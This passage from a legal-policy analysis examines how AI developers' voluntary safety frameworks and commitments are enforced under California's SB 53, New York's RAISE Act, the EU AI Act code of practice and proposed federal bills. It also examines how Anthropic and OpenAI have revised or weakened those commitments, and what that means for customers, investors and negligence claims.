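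OpenAI answered that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in this model, based on its tests and its experts' judgment. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

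A court would first have to decide how to interpret a safety framework. If it treated the framework like a contract, it might interpret unclear wording against OpenAI, which wrote the framework. But SB 53 imposes penalties, and courts are often reluctant to penalize someone for breaking a rule with two reasonable meanings. Good faith would help OpenAI more against a claim that it had misled the public than against a claim that it had broken its framework. The act's good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its own framework has still failed to follow it.

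It is also hard to establish whether a model can act autonomously. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If a framework requires safeguards only when a model has this ability, the state must prove that it does, but if it requires them unless the developer has ruled the ability out, a developer with inconclusive tests must use them. Lawyers drafting frameworks for developers will presumably prefer the first wording.

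The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action on the Midas Project's allegation appears to have followed by early December. California sued OpenAI in November, but that lawsuit arose from the Hugging Face attack. No court has interpreted the duty to follow a framework.

### New York's RAISE Act

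Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expected California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere. New York had already copied much of that law's text. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with legislators to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

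New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Large developers, which are now defined by revenue according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, must publish a safety framework. The act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, as quoted in Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a San Francisco developer cannot avoid it by keeping its engineers out of the state.

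New York is stricter on some points. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million. The bigger difference may be the regulator. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and enforce some of it, while the attorney general can enforce other parts, according to Davis Polk. The department also has broad power to make rules and might use it to specify what a framework must contain, which California's attorney general cannot do under SB 53. The department wrote detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and refused to add a safe harbor to them.

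### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers and offers a code of practice as one way to meet them. The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for each model and the hardware it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

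The code of practice appeared in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups, and the European Commission found it adequate on August 1. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, which companies can sign separately. The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. A provider that signs it must write a safety framework, carry it out and give the Commission's AI Office a copy.

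That chapter requires more than SB 53 does. A signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outside groups. It must keep a register of the devices that hold unreleased weights, encrypt the weights and use multifactor authentication, or achieve the same aims by other means. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt. It still proposes its own risk thresholds, as developers do in California, but it must justify them to the AI Office.

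Signing the code gives a company a recognized way to show that it meets the act's duties. It does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which the act reserves for companies that follow official European standards. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that signs and then ignores the code loses these advantages, but the Commission would still fine it for breaking the act, not the code.

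The code influences even companies that decline to sign it, because they must show that they comply with the law by "alternative adequate means". The Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. A nonsigner that encrypts its weights but keeps no register of devices would, for example, have to explain how it would notice a missing copy.

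Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act, which still applies to Meta's models.

For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions, and it promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine appears to have become public in the first four months, which is unsurprising because the Commission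 must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before ordering it to act. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision. The FCC had no similar power when it accepted the carriers' October letter, nor did President Trump when he signed the Joint Commitment.

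### The UK's telecom security code

The UK has used a code to secure phone networks since 2022. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires providers to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to find and reduce the risk of security compromises. Regulations add specific duties, and a government code of practice gives detailed technical guidance, with deadlines that depend on the provider's size. Companies commented on drafts of the code, but they did not write it and cannot loosen it on their own.

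Under the act, failing to follow the code does not in itself make a provider liable. But courts and Ofcom, the telecom regulator, must take relevant provisions of the code into account in their decisions. If Ofcom suspects that a provider is not following the code, it can require the provider to say whether that is true and explain why. Ofcom can also fine a provider up to 10% of its relevant turnover for breaking the underlying security duties.

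Suppose the code recommends installing a certain kind of patch within 14 days, and a British carrier takes 60. The carrier might persuade Ofcom that the delay was harmless because it had disconnected the faulty equipment on the first day. If it was late only because it had too few engineers, the code would be strong evidence that it broke its duty. A British subscriber suing over stolen call records could cite a specific deadline, which the American carriers' October letter does not contain. She would also have a right to sue for losses caused by a breach of the security duties, but only with Ofcom's consent.

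The UK has no equivalent of its telecom code for frontier AI. The British government published the promises developers made at Seoul, but those promises lack the code's legal standing because no statute requires a court or regulator to consider them.

### Pending federal bills

Congress has considered a national version of SB 53. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have made developers with more than $500 million in revenue publish frameworks. The draft differed from California's act mainly in how it checked compliance. Licensed independent auditors would examine each developer every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per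 day.

The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. It would also have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A developer could therefore have been made to stop even if it had fully followed its own framework.

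In exchange for these federal duties, the June draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models. The ban would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the package would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would have kept their general consumer protection laws, so a case like California's against OpenAI could probably have gone ahead, at least on its claim about misleading statements.

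That bargain had changed by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals and reports that none of them would override stronger state laws. The revised act would set no binding federal safety standards, which suggests that developers' own frameworks would still matter a great deal. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. Promises to withhold a dangerous model, like the one made at Seoul, would matter less because the government would decide whether the model could be released.

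The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a model broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would no longer need to rely on a pledge to show what the developer should have done. None of the three proposals is law.

### Whether these laws weaken the frameworks

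Like FTC enforcement, these laws give developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to protecting its model weights against foreign intelligence services, and another only against ordinary criminals. Foreign spies then steal both models. The first developer may owe a penalty for failing to carry out its security plan, while the second did everything it promised. The first developer will probably be advised by its lawyers to commit to less in its next plan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a related complaint that SB 53 asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

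The evidence that these laws lead developers to dilute their commitments is weak. In 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, the Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had diluted or dropped promises to pause development, according to KQED. But Anthropic blamed competition for its own changes, and many frameworks were already vague before the act took effect.

Defenders of these laws reply that minimum content rules limit how far a company can retreat. SB 53 does this only partly, because a large developer must keep a section on model weights but can weaken it. Publication may discourage weakening, since customers and journalists can compare the new version with the old one and with rivals' versions, and the developer has to give a reason for the change. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers might well care about that reason, though it would probably care more about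 the safety of its own data than about weight security.

A legal minimum works better when it states how much protection is required as well as which subjects a developer must address. The EU's code does this by specifying which attackers a developer must guard against, and the AI Act's duty to provide adequate cybersecurity applies even to a company that has promised nothing. The UK's duties on carriers work the same way. Audits alone do not solve the problem, because an auditor hired to check compliance with a lax plan would have to pass any developer that followed it.

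Higher minimums also have drawbacks. Regulators would have to know what adequate security for a frontier model is, and their rules might be wrong or become outdated. A requirement of merely "adequate" protection would leave companies unsure what to do, and a court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD for that kind of vagueness. The most sensible compromise is probably to write firm rules for the well-understood parts of security, such as access controls and multifactor authentication, and let developers set their own thresholds for dangers that nobody can yet measure well.

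## Whether AI companies keep their commitments, and how easily they can withdraw them

The legal weight of a commitment often depends on whether companies have kept it. Their record can help show whether a regulator was right to rely on the promise, whether the promised practice has become customary, and whether the promise was misleading from the start.

Evidence on whether AI developers keep their commitments is limited. The most thorough study covers only the 2023 White House commitments and stops at the end of 2024.

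### The 2025 study of the White House commitments

For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, four researchers scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The three questions on model weights asked whether a company had cybersecurity practices for them, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access them.

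A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the question asked. The researchers did not use leaks or news reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on about 76%. The whole team settled the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspected that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better. If they are right, those companies were partly pledging to do what they already did, much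 as the carmakers were with their braking pledge.

Some high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their commitments. For example, the average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but companies that made no audio or image models got those points automatically.

Security of model weights had the lowest average, 23% in the detailed results and 17% in the paper's summary. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the score table but is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero. Ten other companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two points out of three.

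A company can score zero on a commitment it has kept, because the scores depend on what companies disclose publicly. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and describing security defenses in detail may help a thief. For example, a developer that keeps its weights on a system only 40 employees can enter, but never says so publicly, would score zero for access even though it kept its promise. A developer that published an access policy and ignored it would still get the point. Some low-scoring companies also mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

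A company can be hard to score even when it publishes its plans. Anthropic did not get the point for limiting access, although in October 2024 it had posted a plan to give staff only temporary access to weights. It called the descriptions in that plan "non-binding", and posting a plan does not show that the company has carried it out.

The study is a good reason for an agency to ask for nonpublic proof before relying on promises like these. It is less useful to a plaintiff suing for negligence, because documents from only four companies, counting Palantir, showed limits on access to model weights, which is too few to establish a custom. The plaintiff would have to get the other companies' records through the courts.

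The FTC might find the researchers' disagreements with companies more useful than the scores, because the disagreements concern what companies say they have already done. Meta, for example, counted publishing material about its models as keeping its promise to share information with other companies and governments. The researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

### Evidence since 2024

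No one appears to have repeated the study with newer data, so most later evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated list of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. In the October 2024 entry, it admitted four shortfalls in the policy's first year. For example, one set of tests for dangerous capabilities was finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

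Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met a target early. It had planned to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as its public bounty program, and it reported finishing in October 2026. Anthropic graded its own work in both cases. Still, a company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to report tests that were three days late, and the claims are specific enough for a regulator to check.

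There is no record yet of whether companies keep the Joint Commitment, because its first deadlines, including the one for hiring an auditor, fall on December 31, 2026. It sets no date for the audits themselves, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the hiring deadline and receive no findings during 2027, so the first scorecard may contain little more than the names of six auditors.

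### Changes to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026.

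The main changes appear in the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full risk assessments after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three | Weaker |
| March 2025 | No duty to design tests for the next safety level in advance | Weaker |
| May 2025 | Main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
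| February 2026 | Promise to hold back dangerous models depends on competitors | Conditional |
| February 2026 | Regular public risk reports and published safety goals | Stronger |
| April 2026 | The trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors can request an outside review | Stronger |
| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all with regular clearance | Weaker |

Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic will match those competitors' safety or wait until it can.

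Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are about to develop such a model, and one of the competitors is careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not alone in the lead and not every competitor is safe. Yet this is probably when outsiders would most want a developer to hold back.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on the whole industry. If one company paused and others did not, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic still publishes what it thinks every developer should do, including protecting the most dangerous models' weights against well-resourced attackers, but it "cannot commit" to doing all of this alone. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations.

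Anthropic did something like that in November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, paused the general release of new advanced models, and began moving to computing systems that would better protect model weights. A company can evidently be more cautious than its policy requires, but outsiders can no longer point to an unconditional promise if Anthropic is less cautious next time.

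*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, defends the February change by arguing that the company had always been free to revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the post concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". This matters for a deception claim because a caveat deep in a long policy may not correct the overall impression.

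Some critics object to companies' conduct as well as the wording of their commitments. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes doesn't. He also calls even the practices it presents as an example to the industry "woefully inadequate".

The May 2025 change was smaller but more directly about security. Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard for its more dangerous models no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. It reasoned that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to trick a public model than to steal one, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. The timing looks bad, though the reasons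 may still be sound.

In 2023, Anthropic promised the White House a robust program for detecting insider threats, among other things, and changing that footnote did not alter the promise. The company could keep the program and still think it would not catch the most skilled insiders. Abandoning the program would have broken the promise, even with the footnote changed.

### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

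OpenAI made its commitments depend on competitors' conduct ten months before Anthropic did. In its revised Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

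OpenAI's commitment is easier to enforce than Anthropic's. OpenAI's safeguards apply unless a rival's release justifies a change, so the company would have to identify the release and show that it had taken the promised steps. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only once someone has shown that the conditions for delay are met, and Anthropic and its competitors would hold most of the evidence.

OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion, such as the mass manipulation of voters, as one of the severe risks its framework tracks, and said it would handle it through its usage rules and other policies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed another change that OpenAI's published summary left out. The 2023 framework had called for safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular task. The new one called for them only if OpenAI planned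 to release the model's weights. Anyone could have found this change by comparing the two frameworks, but not by reading the summary alone.

### Customers who bought before the change

Suppose a hospital signs a three-year storage contract with a cloud company in January because the company's website promises to patch critical flaws within 14 days. In June the company decides to allow itself 45 days instead.

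If the company announces the new deadline on July 1 and starts using it on August 1, its website stays accurate and new customers have no complaint, but the hospital might. If the contract contains the 14-day promise, the company generally cannot change it without the hospital's consent unless the contract allows that. If the promise was only on the website, the hospital would have to rely on promissory estoppel, and a notice saying "we may change this policy" would make it less reasonable to count on 14 days for all three years. The hospital could still reasonably count on 14 days until the company changed the page, so the old promise would cover an attack in late July through a flaw that the company had left open for 30 days.

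The FTC has sometimes protected earlier customers even when a company openly changed its commitments. The pest control company Orkin had promised customers that its annual renewal fee would never rise, then raised it for about 200,000 of them in 1980. The FTC found this unfair without having to show that Orkin had deceived anyone, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1988. Orkin's promise was in signed contracts, so the case is a weaker precedent for a promise on a web page.

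Suppose the cloud company replaces "14" with "45" on its website and tells nobody. New customers can read the true figure, but the hospital still believes the old one, and the company has reason to know that. The FTC could argue that staying silent was a deceptive omission. In 2004 it brought a similar case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, then revised its privacy policy and rented out information it had already collected. Gateway settled. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms could be unfair or deceptive. Both the case and the warning concerned personal data, and no court appears to have applied the same reasoning to a security deadline.

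The company's worst option is to leave "14 days" on the website and start taking 45 days, because that misleads every new customer as well as the hospital.

A customer who pays an AI developer by the month can cancel when the developer announces a weaker safety policy, so the announcement largely protects her. A bank with a two-year contract cannot leave so easily. It may also get little warning, since Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy "prior to or on" the day it takes effect. Anthropic makes a weaker commitment about the safeguards described in its risk reports. It will either keep to them or report noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. Because reports are due every three to six months, the bank could learn that a safeguard was dropped months later, even though Anthropic had followed its policy. But if a salesperson had told the bank in the meantime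 that the safeguard was in place, the policy would not excuse that false statement.

California's SB 53 regulates how companies change their frameworks, but those rules may not apply to a company's best-known policy. Anthropic writes that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". The duty to follow a published framework would then apply mainly to the compliance document, and Anthropic could loosen its better-known policy without changing that document. The state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still cover both.

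If a developer drops a promised safeguard and a stolen model later causes harm, the victim can still use the withdrawn promise as evidence of negligence. An announcement explaining why the safeguard did not work would help the developer in court more than one saying that rivals did not use it, because under *The T.J. Hooper* an industry's common practice is not a complete defense.

### Investors

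Suppose a publicly traded AI developer says in its annual report that outside experts test every model before release, but later stops the tests. If it announces this, its share price may fall, but investors have no fraud claim merely because the company changed its practice.

Dropping a commitment silently is riskier than announcing the change, though not always unlawful. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the main federal securities antifraud rule that covers misleading statements, but a half-truth can. A company may be telling a half-truth if it assures investors that it has "a rigorous testing program" and omits that outside experts no longer take part. Federal courts also disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made, and those that recognize such a duty keep it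 narrow.

Buyers in a public offering have a stronger claim, but courts judge the registration statement as of the day it took effect. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, nine months after the company made its promises conditional, so investors could read the new policy before they bought. A further change in 2027 would not make the 2026 registration statement false.

Investors may also lose money when a company is careful. Anthropic announced its delays 11 days after its shares began trading, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the setbacks costly. In a lawsuit over such a delay, investors would have to show that the company had misled them about its plans, because the pause itself would not be a misstatement.

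### Freedom to revise

AI developers and phone carriers both see the freedom to revise as a main advantage of voluntary commitments. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", and that some of its testing methods became outdated as research advanced. The FCC made a similar argument about carriers, saying that a fixed rule would fall behind attackers. Voluntary commitments also have a long-term benefit, because companies can test a safeguard and replace it if it doesn't work before a legislature requires everyone to use it. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points out that airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators wrote them into law.

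Wildeford also reports critics' main objection, that companies can withdraw whenever they want with "minimal immediate repercussions". For example, Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but removed that commitment in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. If a company can drop a commitment under competitive pressure, the public has the least protection when the company is most tempted to take risks.

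Much of this dispute goes away if a company promises a level of protection and leaves the method open. A cloud company that promises 14 days and later moves to three does not need a right to withdraw, since it can always do more than it promised. A developer that wants to replace one access control with a better one needs some flexibility about methods. Anthropic's policy allows the details of its present safeguards for chemical and biological weapons to change, but commits the company to keeping measures that are "equally or more robust". The critics' objection is strongest for the protections Anthropic recommends for more dangerous models, because it made no such promise about them.

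Anthropic's answer that a careful company gains little by stopping alone is reasonable, but it also supports rules that apply to every developer. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers. Wildeford reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by cutting corners whatever the others do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that avoiding a loss of control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Until a law requires this, the public has to rely on developers to do it voluntarily.

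Phone carriers can abandon their commitments even more easily than AI developers can. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents whose versions critics can compare line by line, but carriers have published no patching deadlines, so a carrier could go back to patching slowly without amending a public document.
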